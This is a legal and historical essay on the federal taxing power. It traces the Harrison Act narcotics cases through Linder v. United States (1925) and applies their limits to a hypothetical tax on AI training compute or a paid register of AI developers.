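# Taxing and registering AI computing power as regulation: Linder v. United States and the limits of the federal taxing power

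## Taxes, police power and AI computing: the background

A regulatory tax is meant to change conduct, not only to raise money. The United States Congress has imposed such taxes since the 1860s on bank notes, margarine, narcotics, firearms and other things, and has often attached rules requiring dealers to register, keep records or sell only to certain buyers. Congress regulates through taxes because the Constitution gives it a very wide power to tax but no general power to regulate for health, safety or morals. In *Linder v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court limited the rules attached to a narcotics tax to those needed to collect the tax. Anyone who wants to use a federal tax on computing power, or a paid register of developers, to slow or supervise the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models has to take that limit into account.

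### What Congress may do

Every federal law must rest on at least one of Congress's enumerated powers, which are the powers listed in the Constitution. Each state, by contrast, has a general power to regulate for health, safety and morals, called the police power. A state can therefore ban lottery tickets simply because its legislators think lotteries corrupt people, but Congress cannot ban them for that reason alone.

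Congress now regulates a great deal under its power over commerce among the states (the commerce power). Its lack of a general police power seldom limits it, but still can. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), according to Justia's *Federal Police Power*, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on possessing guns at or near schools. The government had argued that guns in school zones harm the national economy. The Court replied that this reasoning would turn the commerce power into the general police power that the states keep.

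The taxing power is listed separately. Article I, section 8, clause 1 allows Congress to "lay and collect Taxes, Duties, Imposts and Excises", and the Congressional Research Service primer *The Federal Taxing Power* (2024) identifies few express limits on this power. Congress may not tax exports, and it must apportion "direct" taxes, chiefly taxes on land and on persons, among the states by population. In 1861, for example, Congress apportioned a $20 million tax on real property, under which New York owed $2,603,918.67 and the Territory of Dakota $3,241.33. Apportionment makes a tax on anything concentrated in a few places nearly unworkable, because a populous state with little of what is taxed would need a ruinous rate to raise its full share.

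Excise taxes do not have to be apportioned. An excise is a tax on an activity, a transaction or the making or use of a good. A special tax, also called an occupational tax, is an excise charged as a fixed annual amount for carrying on a listed business. Excises must be uniform throughout the United States, but this rule concerns only geography. In the National Constitution Center's example, Congress may tax truck tires differently from bicycle tires as long as the truck tire rates are the same in every state. The Supreme Court has even let Congress exempt certain Alaskan oil from a tax, because Congress had neutral reasons such as the harsh climate and the remoteness of the wells. A single national rate on computing would therefore be uniform even if most of the large data centers were in five states.

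People hide things from tax collectors, so Congress adds supporting rules to its taxes. These are duties or bans, such as registration, record keeping or a limit on who may buy, that Congress defends as a help to collection. They usually rest on the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws suited to carrying out its other powers. The taxing power is enough to justify a tax but not a supporting rule, and the Supreme Court was enforcing that difference as early as 1869.

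An 1867 revenue act made it a crime to sell petroleum lamp oil that caught fire below 110 degrees Fahrenheit, and prosecutors indicted a man named Dewitt for offering such oil in Detroit. The government's lawyers argued that the ban supported the federal tax on other lamp oils. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dewitt*, Chief Justice Salmon Chase noted that Congress had not taxed the forbidden oil. The ban could raise revenue only by pushing customers toward taxed oils, a benefit he found "too remote and too uncertain" to justify it. Chase contrasted the ban with the rules for distillers, which applied to the liquor that Congress taxed and plainly helped secure the revenue. Congress had also repealed the special taxes on lamp oil in 1868 but left the ban in place, which further weakened the government's argument. The Court held that the ban was a police regulation and therefore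 void within the states.

### When does a tax become regulation?

Dewitt's case was easy because Congress had not taxed the thing it banned. The hard cases are those in which Congress does tax the thing, and heavily. The Supreme Court observed in a 1937 opinion, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that "every tax is in some measure regulatory", since any tax hinders the activity it falls on. Judges therefore could not strike down every tax that changed behavior without eliminating taxes altogether. But if they upheld everything that Congress called a tax, Congress could acquire the police power by writing a detailed code of conduct and charging people for departing from it. Since the Civil War, courts have been trying to determine when a tax becomes regulation that Congress may not enact.

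Their early answers favored Congress. An 1864 revenue act required sellers of liquor and lottery tickets to buy a federal license, and prosecutors indicted sellers who had none, including some in New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts, where state law already banned the trade. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *License Tax Cases*, from its December 1866 term, the sellers argued that a license is a permission and that Congress had no power to permit a trade inside a state, least of all a criminal one. Chase accepted that Congress had no such power and upheld the law anyway, because the licenses permitted nothing: they were "mere receipts for taxes". A seller who paid was safe from federal penalties for nonpayment and as exposed to state prosecution as before. (Congress had by then replaced the word "license" with "special tax", which removed the ambiguity.)

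That left open how high a tax could go. During the war Congress had created a national paper currency, and in 1866 it imposed a 10 percent tax on the notes of state banks, which had until recently paid about 1 percent a year. The Veazie Bank of Maine paid under protest and sued, arguing among other things that so high a rate showed a purpose to destroy its business. In *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tax on two grounds. First, judges may not limit an acknowledged power because Congress uses it harshly, since Congress answers to voters for that. Second, Congress could have restrained rival notes anyway under its power to provide a currency. Justice Samuel Nelson, dissenting with Justice David Davis, thought the tax fell on the states' power to charter banks and could destroy that power.

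The decision would protect a crushing tax on any product if it rested on deference to Congress, but only one on money if it rested on the currency power. Earlier in the opinion, Chase had conceded that Congress would abuse the taxing power if it taxed "for ends inconsistent with the limited grants of power".

*McCray v. United States* (1904) settled for a time whether courts would examine Congress's motives for a tax. Margarine could be made for half the price of butter (Gillman, Graber and Whittington 2013), and the dairy industry mobilized against it. By 1902 the federal tax was a quarter of a cent a pound on plain margarine and ten cents a pound on margarine artificially colored to look like butter. The government sued McCray, a licensed retailer, for a $50 penalty over a fifty-pound package that bore 12.5 cents' worth of stamps instead of five dollars' worth. McCray replied that nobody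 would buy white margarine and that the higher rate would destroy the industry. The Supreme Court majority assumed for argument's sake that he was right and still upheld the tax, reasoning that the act on its face levied an excise and that courts do not inquire into Congress's motives. The majority acknowledged that the bank note decision had rested partly on the currency power, but applied the same deference to the margarine tax.

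Three justices dissented. The majority conceded that courts would have to step in if Congress ever used a tax solely to destroy rights that no free government could destroy. It did not think the tax on colored margarine fit that description, because the states were free to ban the product as a fraud on butter buyers. Oddly, this made a state's power to ban a product part of the case for letting Congress tax it out of existence, although nobody in the litigation thought Congress could ban it directly within a state.

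By 1914, courts would almost never strike down a tax that looked like one, but a rule attached to it could be challenged if it had nothing to do with collecting the tax. Congress passed its narcotics law, the Harrison Act, that year. The act combined a special tax of one dollar a year with strict rules on sales, according to the 1919 opinion reprinted by Casemine.

### Computing power as a thing to tax

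Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP count is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

There are two common ways to count the operations. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the time they run. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, working at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. The second, a rule of thumb for language models, multiplies six operations by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 400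 billion parameters and 14.5 trillion training tokens also comes to about 3.5 × 10^25. Because the two methods use different records, an auditor can check one against the other.

Regulators count training compute mostly because they lack a better measure. They care about what a model can do, but nobody knows that reliably until the model exists. Developers can estimate the number of operations beforehand, since they have to plan the run and reserve the chips. More compute has generally meant more capable models, and it costs so much that a high threshold covers a few rich companies and exempts university laboratories. For these reasons, some statutes already set thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP). But better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a threshold that only the most advanced models reach one year may describe an ordinary model a few years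 later.

Training compute is similar to margarine and bank notes for the purposes of tax collection. It can be counted in units, and at the largest scale it is supplied by a small number of chip makers and data center operators, who already keep records for billing. Congress once required state banks to report their notes in circulation each month, and a monthly report of operations performed would be no more unusual.

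Unlike margarine, computing power can be used from a distance. A pound of margarine has to reach the buyer, but a developer in California can rent chips in Texas or Norway, run the training remotely and bring home only a file. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, raises a similar problem in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). He argues that AI programs are nearly impossible to locate and very easy to move, so countries should tax them according to where their users are. His proposal concerns finished programs. Training is harder to move because it needs buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, but the next building can still be built abroad. If Congress taxed only operations performed in the United States, some training would leave. If it taxed American developers wherever they trained, the Treasury would need records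 from foreign data centers, so Congress would need more supporting rules, the part of such laws that courts have been readier to strike down.

### Two designs and four questions

The case law can be applied to two simple designs. The first is an excise on training compute at a flat rate per operation, perhaps only above a threshold. At ten cents per 10^18 operations, the training run described above would owe about $3.5 million. If its chips rented for two dollars an hour, the rental bill would be $48 million, so the tax would add about 7 percent. At ten dollars per 10^18 operations, the tax would be about $350 million, about seven times the rental bill, and would invite comparison with the tax on colored margarine. The excise applies to using chips rather than owning them because a tax on property as such might count as a direct tax and need apportionment.

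The other design is a registration fee. Each developer above a certain size would pay a yearly sum and list its name, its training sites and perhaps an account of its safety practices in a federal register. Congress could frame the payment as a special tax or as a user fee, which is a charge for a government service or for the cost of supervising the payer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ban on taxing exports does not apply to user fees, and a charge that funds one particular program need not begin in the House of Representatives, as general revenue bills must. If Congress relied on the taxing power alone, registration could not serve as a permit. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in the lottery and liquor cases, a receipt for the payment would not give the developer permission to operate, and it would be no defense against a state's AI law.

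Four questions apply to both designs.

1. Does it raise revenue? Courts have upheld taxes that brought in very little. But the ideal regulatory tax, as Avi-Yonah remarks, raises nothing, because it has ended the conduct it falls on. A compute tax that worked perfectly would thus remove the best evidence that it was a tax.

2. Is it really a penalty? A penalty punishes unlawful conduct, and Congress cannot turn one into a tax by relabeling it. A flat rate per operation declares nothing unlawful. A rate that rose tenfold for any developer who skipped a safety test would look much more like a fine.

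3. Does each supporting rule help collection? A duty to report how many operations a data center performed plainly does. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities tells the Treasury nothing about how much tax is due, and a court could treat it as the U.S. Supreme Court treated the ban on volatile lamp oil.

4. Does another federal power support it? The tax on state bank notes had the currency power behind it. For AI the obvious candidate is the commerce power, since the large developers sell across state lines. Where that power reaches, Congress may demand registration outright and may issue licenses that confer real authority, a possibility that Chase expressly left open in 1866. Where it does not, the rule has to survive as part of a tax.

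## The Harrison Act upheld: Doremus and Webb (1919)

In 1914 Congress wanted to confine opium and cocaine to medical use, and it chose a tax because its advisers saw no other federal power that would reach a druggist selling over the counter. The Senate Committee on Finance's *Registration of Persons Dealing in Opium* (1914), which reprints a House committee's report, states that the United States, with about 90 million people, imported and used more than 400,000 pounds of opium a year. A survey of doctors had put the medical need at 75,000 pounds at most, and Italy, with 33 million people, used about 6,000. Most states already required a prescription, but their officials thought those laws would stay largely ineffective while the drugs moved freely across state lines. The United States had also committed itself to act by signing an international opium convention at The Hague in 1912.

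A federal opium commission spent five years canvassing importers, manufacturers, doctors and state officials. Together with a committee from the State, Treasury and Justice departments, it concluded that Congress could get what it wanted "only by customs law and by the exertion of the Federal taxing power". Customs law applied at the border, where Congress had banned opium imports for nonmedical use in 1909. Courts then read the commerce power as not reaching sales inside a state, so Congress needed the tax to regulate those sales.

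Raising revenue was plainly a secondary purpose of the Harrison Act. Government lawyers later told the U.S. Supreme Court that the bill had come from the State Department, not the Treasury. *Traffic in Opium* (1914), a U.S. House of Representatives report on the final compromise between the two chambers, estimated that at least 250,000 manufacturers, dealers, doctors, dentists and veterinarians would have to register. At a dollar each, they would pay about $250,000 a year, and Congress set aside $150,000 to enforce the law. The tax might therefore cover its own costs but raise little more.

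### How the Act worked

Section 1 of the Harrison Act, printed in the U.S. Congress's *Public Acts of the Sixty-Third Congress of the United States* (1914), applied to everyone who produced, imported, manufactured, sold or gave away opium, coca leaves or drugs made from them, including doctors. They had to register their name and every place of business with the local collector of internal revenue and pay a special tax of one dollar a year. Dealing in the drugs without doing both was a crime.

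Registration mattered mainly because it was the only way to get order forms. Under section 2, nobody could sell the drugs or give them away without a written order from the recipient on a form issued by the Commissioner of Internal Revenue. Collectors sold these forms only to people who had registered and paid the tax, charged at most a dollar per hundred, and put the buyer's name on each one.

A druggist who wanted morphine from a wholesaler filled in a form and a duplicate. The wholesaler kept the form for two years and the druggist kept the duplicate, so an inspector who visited both could compare them. The collector could also demand a sworn statement of everything the druggist had received over the previous three months, with dates, quantities and suppliers. An addict outside the trade could not get the forms, so nobody could lawfully sell to him this way.

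Patients got their drugs through two exceptions. A registered doctor could dispense drugs to a patient "in the course of his professional practice only", and had to record the date, the amount and the patient's name and address unless he was attending the patient in person. A druggist could fill a registered doctor's written prescription, and had to keep the prescription for two years. Congress did not define "professional practice" or "prescription", and most of the later disputes came from those words.

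Some of the other rules are hard to explain as ways to collect a one-dollar tax. Treasury agents could inspect the order forms and prescriptions, but so could state and city officials who enforced local drug laws. Section 6 exempted weak preparations, such as a cough syrup with no more than an eighth of a grain of heroin per ounce. (The House had wanted a twelfth and the Senate a quarter.) The Senate Committee on Finance explained that such mixtures were too weak to form a habit, which would justify an exemption in a health law but does little to justify one in a tax. A compute tax that applied only to training runs large enough to be thought dangerous would also base its exemption on safety.

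Section 8 made it a crime for "any person" to possess the drugs without having registered and paid the tax. Possession alone counted as evidence of guilt, and a defendant who relied on an exemption, such as a doctor's good-faith prescription, had to prove that it applied. Breaking any rule in the Act was punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $2,000, or both.

### Possession and the revenue limit: Jin Fuey Moy (1916)

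Read literally, section 8 banned possessing narcotics without a prescription anywhere in the country. Prosecutors tested that reading by charging Jin Fuey Moy, a Pittsburgh doctor, with conspiring to put a dram of morphine (60 grains) into the possession of Willie Martin, an unregistered addict. They alleged that Moy did this by writing a prescription he knew had no medical purpose. The district judge threw out the indictment, ruling that section 8 applied only to people who had to register and that Martin, as a mere user, did not.

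In *United States v. Jin Fuey Moy* (1916), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him. According to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's summary, the government had argued that Congress made the Act look like a tax to give it "a coating of constitutionality", but that it was really a police measure that helped carry out the opium convention. The government also argued that "any person" in the Act literally meant anyone.

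Holmes relied on the rule that courts should, where they fairly can, read a statute to avoid serious constitutional doubt, and he did not hold that such a law would be void. He found two such doubts. If anyone produced opium within a state, a federal ban on possessing it would raise "the gravest question of power", and he cited the lamp oil case of 1869 on this point. The treaty might have supplied the missing power, but the Act did not purport to carry out a treaty, and the convention did not require this rule. Holmes also noted that a large share of Americans probably had some opium preparation at home. He would not assume, without unmistakable words, that Congress meant to make them all presumptive criminals facing five years in prison.

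The Court therefore read "any person not registered" to mean anyone who was required to register and had not. It accepted that Congress had a moral purpose as well as a fiscal one, but held that Congress could pursue the moral one only "within the limits of a revenue measure". Justices Charles Evans Hughes and Mahlon Pitney dissented without giving reasons.

After this decision, an addict did not break federal law merely by possessing morphine. To control what addicts took, the government had to prosecute their suppliers, many of whom were doctors and druggists who had registered and paid the tax.

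### Doremus and the reasonable-relation test

Doremus, a Texas doctor, was one of them. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Doremus* (1919), the indictment accused him of selling 500 heroin tablets, each a sixth of a grain, to a man named Ameris. One count charged that he made the sale without an official order form. Another charged that he sold the tablets outside his professional practice, to gratify the appetite of Ameris, whom he knew to be an addict. The district court dismissed the case, ruling that section 2 was not a revenue measure and invaded the states' police power.

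The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four on March 3, 1919. Nobody appeared for Doremus, so the Court heard only the government's side. Congress had raised the taxes a week earlier, but the case concerned the original one-dollar tax.

The government's lawyers were less frank about the Act's purpose than they had been in 1916. They now presented the whole Act as a way to catch untaxed dealers. They argued that because dealers owed the tax and consumers did not, a dealer could escape it by posing as a consumer, and the drugs were small and easy to pass on. Congress therefore had to make sure that anyone who bought as a patient really was one, so it required doctors to supply only genuine patients and druggists to supply only people with genuine prescriptions. The lawyers admitted that the Act also had a moral purpose, but called it secondary.

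Justice William Day accepted this for the majority. If a law has "some reasonable relation" to the taxing power, he wrote, courts may not strike it down because of the motives behind it. He drew that principle from the bank note and margarine cases, where the challengers had attacked the tax itself. The dispute in 1919 was over the rules supporting the tax, since nobody doubted that Congress could charge drug dealers a dollar. Day extended to those rules much of the deference that the Court had given to taxes.

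He applied the test to what the buyer might do with the tablets. Ameris, an addict, might not have wanted so many for himself. He might have sold some, which would have made him an unregistered dealer who owed the one-dollar tax. By keeping doctors from supplying such people, Congress reduced the chance of secret, untaxed sales and kept the trade "aboveboard" and open to inspectors.

The quantity makes this story somewhat more plausible. The tablets held about 83 grains of heroin, or 670 to 1,330 ordinary doses according to the standard reference book that the Court consulted in a later case. But the indictment did not charge that Ameris had sold any, and it alleged that Doremus sold him the tablets to satisfy his own craving. If Ameris did sell some, the Treasury lost one dollar a year. For Day, it was enough that Congress "may have deemed it wise" to guard against resale, without proof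 that Ameris or addicts in general resold drugs.

The standard also weakened as the opinion went on. Day began with a "reasonable" relation to taxing, then asked whether the rules had "any relation" to raising revenue, and finally upheld them because he could not agree that they had nothing to do with collecting it. Hardly any limit on buyers would fail that last test. Any buyer of a taxed good might resell it without paying the tax, so any rule that reduces the number of buyers also reduces the number of possible evaders. By this logic, Congress could forbid nearly all sales of a taxed good and defend the ban as a precaution against evasion. The Court had been far more demanding about the lamp oil ban in 1869, though in that case Congress had not taxed the forbidden product.

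If Congress taxed computing power, Day's reasoning would easily support a rule that data centers may rent large clusters of chips only to registered developers, because an unregistered customer might train a model without paying the tax.

Chief Justice Edward White dissented, joined by Justices Joseph McKenna, Willis Van Devanter and James McReynolds. White had written the margarine opinion, so he did not oppose regulatory taxes in general. He objected to the rules on sales, not to the one-dollar tax, and called those rules "a mere attempt by Congress to exert a power not delegated", namely the states' police power. The dissent was brief and did not explain why the resale argument failed or how close a connection to revenue White would have required. McReynolds took up the second question six years later in his opinion in *Linder*.

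### Webb: what counts as a prescription

On the same day, in *Webb v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court answered three questions of law that a federal appeals court had certified to it before the appeals court decided the case. A jury had convicted Webb, a Memphis doctor, and Goldbaum, a Memphis druggist, of conspiring to violate the Act.

The facts were bad for Webb and Goldbaum. Webb wrote morphine prescriptions for any habitual user who asked, in whatever amount the user wanted, at fifty cents each. Goldbaum filled more than 4,000 of these prescriptions in eleven months. Over the same period, he bought thirty times as much morphine as the average Memphis druggist who did more business overall. A user named Rabens came from another state and left with ten prescriptions for a dram each, every one in a different false name. Goldbaum filled them all at once, giving Rabens 600 grains,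 or about 3,000 ordinary doses.

As taxpayers, though, both men had done everything the Act required. They had registered and paid the tax, and Goldbaum had bought his stock from wholesalers on the official forms and kept all his records. The prosecution argued that he had used the forms for a forbidden purpose, because supplying addicts on Webb's orders was not lawful business.

The first question was whether section 2 prohibited druggists from selling morphine to people who had no prescription and could not obtain order forms. Day answered that it did. The second was whether that reading made the prohibition unconstitutional, and he answered no, relying on *Doremus* for both answers.

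The third question asked whether a doctor's order for morphine counts as a prescription if its purpose is to keep a habitual user comfortable by maintaining the habit, not to cure it. Day offered no reasoning beyond saying that calling such an order a prescription would be "so plain a perversion of meaning" that it needed no discussion. The four *Doremus* dissenters dissented again, for the same reasons.

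This answer did more than *Doremus* to turn the tax into medical regulation, because Day gave no revenue reason for it. In the question, the doctor ordered enough morphine to maintain the user's habit. A user who took all of it would have nothing to resell, so the resale argument about Ameris would not apply. Whether a doctor should keep such a person comfortable or insist on a cure is a medical question that does not affect the dollar of tax the Treasury collects.

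One can make a revenue argument. An inspector cannot tell how much morphine an addict really takes, so if doctors may supply whatever addicts request, some addicts will request extra and sell it. Rabens and his ten false names make this plausible. But Day did not make this argument or mention the rule of 1916, under which the Court had read the Act narrowly to keep it safely within the taxing power. Instead, he chose the reading that gave the federal government more control over doctors.

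The Court could have decided *Webb* on narrower grounds. An order written in a false name, or without examining the patient, is not a prescription by any standard, and that would have been enough to decide the case against Webb and Goldbaum. But the appeals court left false names and quantities out of the question it sent to the Supreme Court, so the answer seemed to cover even an honest doctor with a single patient. In *Linder*, the Supreme Court denied that the answer went that far. A compute tax could create the same problem if Congress exempted "responsible" training runs and left judges to decide which runs qualified.

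Prosecutors used the new rule heavily. Annual convictions under the Act rose from below 500 in most of its early years to nearly 5,000 by 1923, according to the New York Academy of Medicine's *"FEAR Narcotic Drugs!" The Passage of the Harrison Act*.

### From bad faith to large quantities: 1920 and 1922

Jin Fuey Moy returned to the Supreme Court in 1920 and this time lost. The opinion, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports, Volume 254* (1921), describes a business much like Webb's. Jin Fuey Moy charged a dollar for each dram he prescribed and prescribed 8 to 16 drams at a time for strangers who said they used morphine. He sent all of these customers to one Pittsburgh drugstore, which filled hundreds of his prescriptions a month. When a customer asked him to telephone ahead, he replied that he and the store did business together.

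His lawyers argued that a doctor who writes a prescription does not "sell" anything. Justice Pitney, writing for the Court, answered that anyone who helps bring about an illegal sale is guilty of it as a principal. He treated the constitutional question as settled by *Doremus*. He then stated the limit on doctors more broadly than Day had, writing that the exemption for professional practice did not cover a distribution meant to "satisfy the craving of one addicted to the use of the drug". No justice recorded a dissent, perhaps because the facts were so plain.

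The government next applied the rule to a doctor whose honesty it did not dispute. In New York, Behrman had given an addict named Willie King three prescriptions for a total of 150 grains of heroin, 360 of morphine and 210 of cocaine. According to the indictment, King was to take the drugs himself, in divided doses over several days, and had no illness except addiction. The indictment did not charge bad faith. In the argument printed with the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Behrman* (1922), the government's lawyers admitted that addiction is a disease and that Behrman sincerely believed he could cure it this way. But they called his method "a mere pretense" because, they argued, no addict could recover by it.

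Those lawyers also discussed the Act's "revenue feature" separately from its role as "a measure aimed to prevent drug addiction". The Court had ruled in 1916 that the Act could serve the second role only within the limits of the first, but by 1922 the government was basing arguments directly on the second.

Day, writing for six justices, upheld the indictment. Congress had not made intent part of the offense, so prosecutors did not have to charge it. The drugs came to more than 3,000 ordinary doses, and the man who received them had only what Day called his own weakened will to restrain him. Day thought that such prescriptions could only feed the addiction or lead to illegal transfers to other people. Resale was therefore still part of his reasoning, but only as one of two possible results, and feeding the addiction had no connection with the tax.

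Holmes dissented, joined by McReynolds and Justice Louis Brandeis. He objected to the Court's reading of the statute but did not question the taxing power; he and Brandeis had been in the *Doremus* majority. Holmes argued that Congress had plainly exempted prescriptions a doctor writes honestly in the course of his practice, and that a court could not make one a crime "without a word of warning" because it found the doctor foolish. He thought the facts suggested bad faith, but said the government should then have charged it and let a jury decide.

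Day conceded that prescribing an addict a single dose, "or even a number of doses", might not be a crime, but he did not specify how many would be too many.

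## Linder v. United States (1925)

In March 1922 the Supreme Court left open how many doses of a narcotic a doctor could give an addict without committing a federal crime. Five days later, on April 1, Charles Linder, a licensed and registered doctor in Spokane, Washington, gave a woman named Ida Casey one tablet of morphine and three of cocaine. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Linder v. United States* (1925). In the opinion, Justice McReynolds explained how far Congress may regulate people through a tax.

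### Four tablets

The indictment, dated June 26, 1922, followed the pattern prosecutors had used against Behrman. They alleged that Linder knew Casey habitually used both drugs, that she had no other disease requiring them, and that he let her take the tablets away to use in divided doses. They added that the tablets were more than enough to satisfy her craving if she took them all at once, and that nothing stopped her from passing them on. They did not allege that Linder acted in bad faith, that he departed from medical standards, or that Casey was not really his patient.

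Casey had no official order form, so Linder was guilty unless the Harrison Act's exception for professional practice covered him. The case depended on whether relieving an addict's craving could count as professional practice.

Linder and Casey told the jury different stories. As Rufus King recounts in *The Drug Hang Up, America's Fifty-Year Folly*, Linder testified that Casey had complained of great pain from a stomach ailment and said her regular doctor was unavailable. Casey swore she had told him she was an addict. King, a fierce critic of federal drug enforcement, describes her as an informer for the Treasury, whose agents came through a crowded waiting room on a Saturday afternoon, searched the office and took Linder to jail. (King misdates all this to 1924, but April 1, 1922 was indeed a Saturday.)

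The trial judge told the jurors to acquit if they had a reasonable doubt about whether Linder honestly believed that Casey had cancer or a stomach ulcer and wanted to relieve her pain. The judge also told them that Linder was guilty if he knew she used narcotics and supplied them for the purpose of "catering to her appetite or satisfying her cravings". Under these instructions, the jury could not acquit a doctor who knew that his patient was an addict and sincerely thought that relieving her was good medicine. The jury convicted Linder on this count and acquitted him on the others. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the conviction.

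In the Supreme Court, Linder's lawyer, George Turner, argued that the lower courts had invented the rule against satisfying cravings. Congress had not used the word "addict" in the Act. Turner said that an addict deprived of the drug suffers as intensely as someone with a disease, and that a doctor's business is to relieve suffering as well as to cure. He also argued that a registered doctor who keeps the required records is "above board at least", whatever his motive, so the government loses little or no tax revenue. The Act was therefore unconstitutional, he said, to the extent that it made such a doctor a criminal.

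The government's lawyers first asked the Court to dismiss the case because Linder had not challenged the indictment in the lower courts. McReynolds did not discuss this objection. On the merits, the lawyers argued that *Behrman* settled the matter. The two indictments used the same language except for the quantities, which the lawyers called immaterial. On that theory, a doctor who gave an addict a single tablet could go to prison for five years.

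### McReynolds's reasoning

McReynolds started from the Court's 1916 ruling that Congress could pursue a moral aim through the Harrison Act only within the limits of a revenue measure. He supported it with a broader principle from *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the 1819 national bank case, that Congress may not use one of its powers as a pretext for reaching objects the Constitution did not entrust to it. McReynolds wrote that a provision is invalid if it is "not naturally and reasonably adapted to the effective exercise of such power" and serves solely to achieve something plainly reserved to the states. He cited, among other decisions, the 1869 lamp oil case and the 1922 child labor tax case.

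Medicine was one of those reserved subjects. McReynolds thought it obvious that the federal government could not directly control medical practice within the states. It could regulate doctors incidentally while taxing them, but not in matters "plainly inappropriate and unnecessary to reasonable enforcement of a revenue measure". Under this standard, Congress may adopt a rule that reasonably helps to enforce the tax, even if the rule is not indispensable.

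McReynolds then interpreted the Act with that limit in mind, avoiding serious constitutional doubt as Holmes had in 1916. Congress had not said how doctors should treat addicts, whom McReynolds described as "diseased and proper subjects for such treatment". He would not conclude that a doctor had acted outside medical practice merely because he gave an addict four small tablets in good faith and in the ordinary course of practice. A doctor who only pretended to practice medicine would still be guilty, and courts would have to distinguish pretense from real practice on the evidence in each case.

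Finally, McReynolds considered the revenue. He saw "no reasonable probability" that Casey would sell the tablets, and no facts in the indictment that would seriously endanger the collection of the tax. The sums were tiny. Since 1919 Congress had charged doctors three dollars a year and retail dealers six, and had taxed the drugs themselves at one cent an ounce, which the stamp on the original package covered. If Casey had gone into business with her four tablets, the Treasury would have lost six dollars. (If Rufus King is right that she was an informer, she was probably going to hand them to the agents. But the Court considered only what the indictment alleged.)

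This is a much stricter inquiry than the one in *Doremus*, where it was enough for Day that an addict might resell his tablets. McReynolds asked whether resale was likely on the facts alleged.

One reasonable objection to McReynolds's approach is that tax collectors need general rules because they cannot check what each patient does with a drug. A ban on supplying addicts might reduce untaxed resale overall even if Casey would have taken every tablet. McReynolds answered only that enforcing the tax "demands no such drastic rule". He presumably meant that records and attention to large quantities would already catch most resale. If so, a total ban would raise almost no extra revenue while controlling how every doctor in the country treated addiction. That seems right for four tablets, but neither his opinion nor Day's contains evidence about how often addicts resold their drugs.

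### How the Court narrowed its earlier decisions

McReynolds quoted Day's main conclusions from *Doremus* and accepted that the Court had upheld the tax. He overruled nothing, but he treated the "sharp division of the court" in that case, where he had dissented, as a reason to interpret the Act strictly. This was an odd use of a close vote, since a five-to-four decision binds lower courts just as a unanimous one does.

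*Webb* was a more serious obstacle. There the Court had said that an order for enough morphine to keep a habitual user comfortable was not a prescription, and McReynolds described Linder's tablets as meant to keep Casey comfortable. He distinguished *Webb* by reading the Court's answer together with the facts of the case. The appeals court's question had specified neither a quantity nor a period of use, and Webb had conspired with a druggist to sell morphine in bulk without considering individual patients. He concluded that the answer did not forbid every prescription meant "temporarily to alleviate an addict's pains". The word "temporarily" leaves it doubtful whether a doctor could lawfully maintain an addict's habit for years.

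In the 1920 *Jin Fuey Moy* decision, Pitney wrote that the medical exception did not cover drugs meant to satisfy an addict's craving. McReynolds limited that statement to circumstances like those of Jin Fuey Moy, a doctor who took a fixed sum per dram and so had really joined in selling drugs.

*Behrman* was the hardest precedent to distinguish, because the government had admitted the doctor's sincerity in that case and Day had held that prosecutors did not have to charge a bad intent. McReynolds treated the quantity as evidence of intent. Behrman had prescribed "three thousand ordinary doses!", he wrote, and giving that much to a known addict without explanation seemed enough to show forbidden sales and rule out honest practice, whereas Linder's four tablets did not.

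That is hard to reconcile with what Day wrote. In substance, the Court had adopted the position of the three *Behrman* dissenters, who thought a doctor committed no crime by prescribing honestly. All three, including McReynolds, were still on the Court in 1925, while four of the six justices in the *Behrman* majority, including Day, had left.

### What the Court held

The Court held narrowly that a registered doctor does not commit a crime under section 2 of the Harrison Act by giving an addict a moderate amount of narcotics to take without supervision, if the doctor acts in good faith and by fair medical standards to relieve conditions caused by addiction. It did not say how much was moderate. Prosecutors had alleged only such conduct against Linder, so the Court reversed his conviction and sent the case back to the lower courts.

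The Court left the whole statute in force. Doctors still had to register, pay the tax and keep records, dealers still needed the order forms, and a doctor who sold prescriptions to anyone who asked still committed a crime.

McReynolds's statements about invalid provisions and medical practice are therefore usually best treated as dicta, remarks that do not decide the case or bind later courts. Readers can easily miss this because the summary at the head of the opinion in the official reports begins with the constitutional statements and states the holding only in its fifth point.

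### A limit on Congress or a rule for reading statutes?

Lawyers can read *Linder* in two ways. On the strong reading, a supporting rule that does not help collect a tax is void, however clearly Congress writes it. On the weak reading, judges should interpret an unclear rule so that it stays close to tax collection, but the case does not settle how they should treat a clear one. The difference would matter a great deal for a compute tax if Congress wrote that no taxpayer may train a model without first passing a safety test. A judge would have little to interpret, so the weak reading would not settle whether the rule was valid, while the strong reading would void it unless it helped collect the tax.

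The best argument for the strong reading is that McReynolds had no reason to read the Act so narrowly unless the Constitution barred Congress from regulating medicine through a tax. Congress had not rewritten the medical exception since *Behrman*, and he reached a different result largely because he thought a broader reading would take the Act outside the taxing power. He also called the limit "established doctrine", with some justification, since the Court had refused to enforce the lamp oil ban for a similar reason in 1869.

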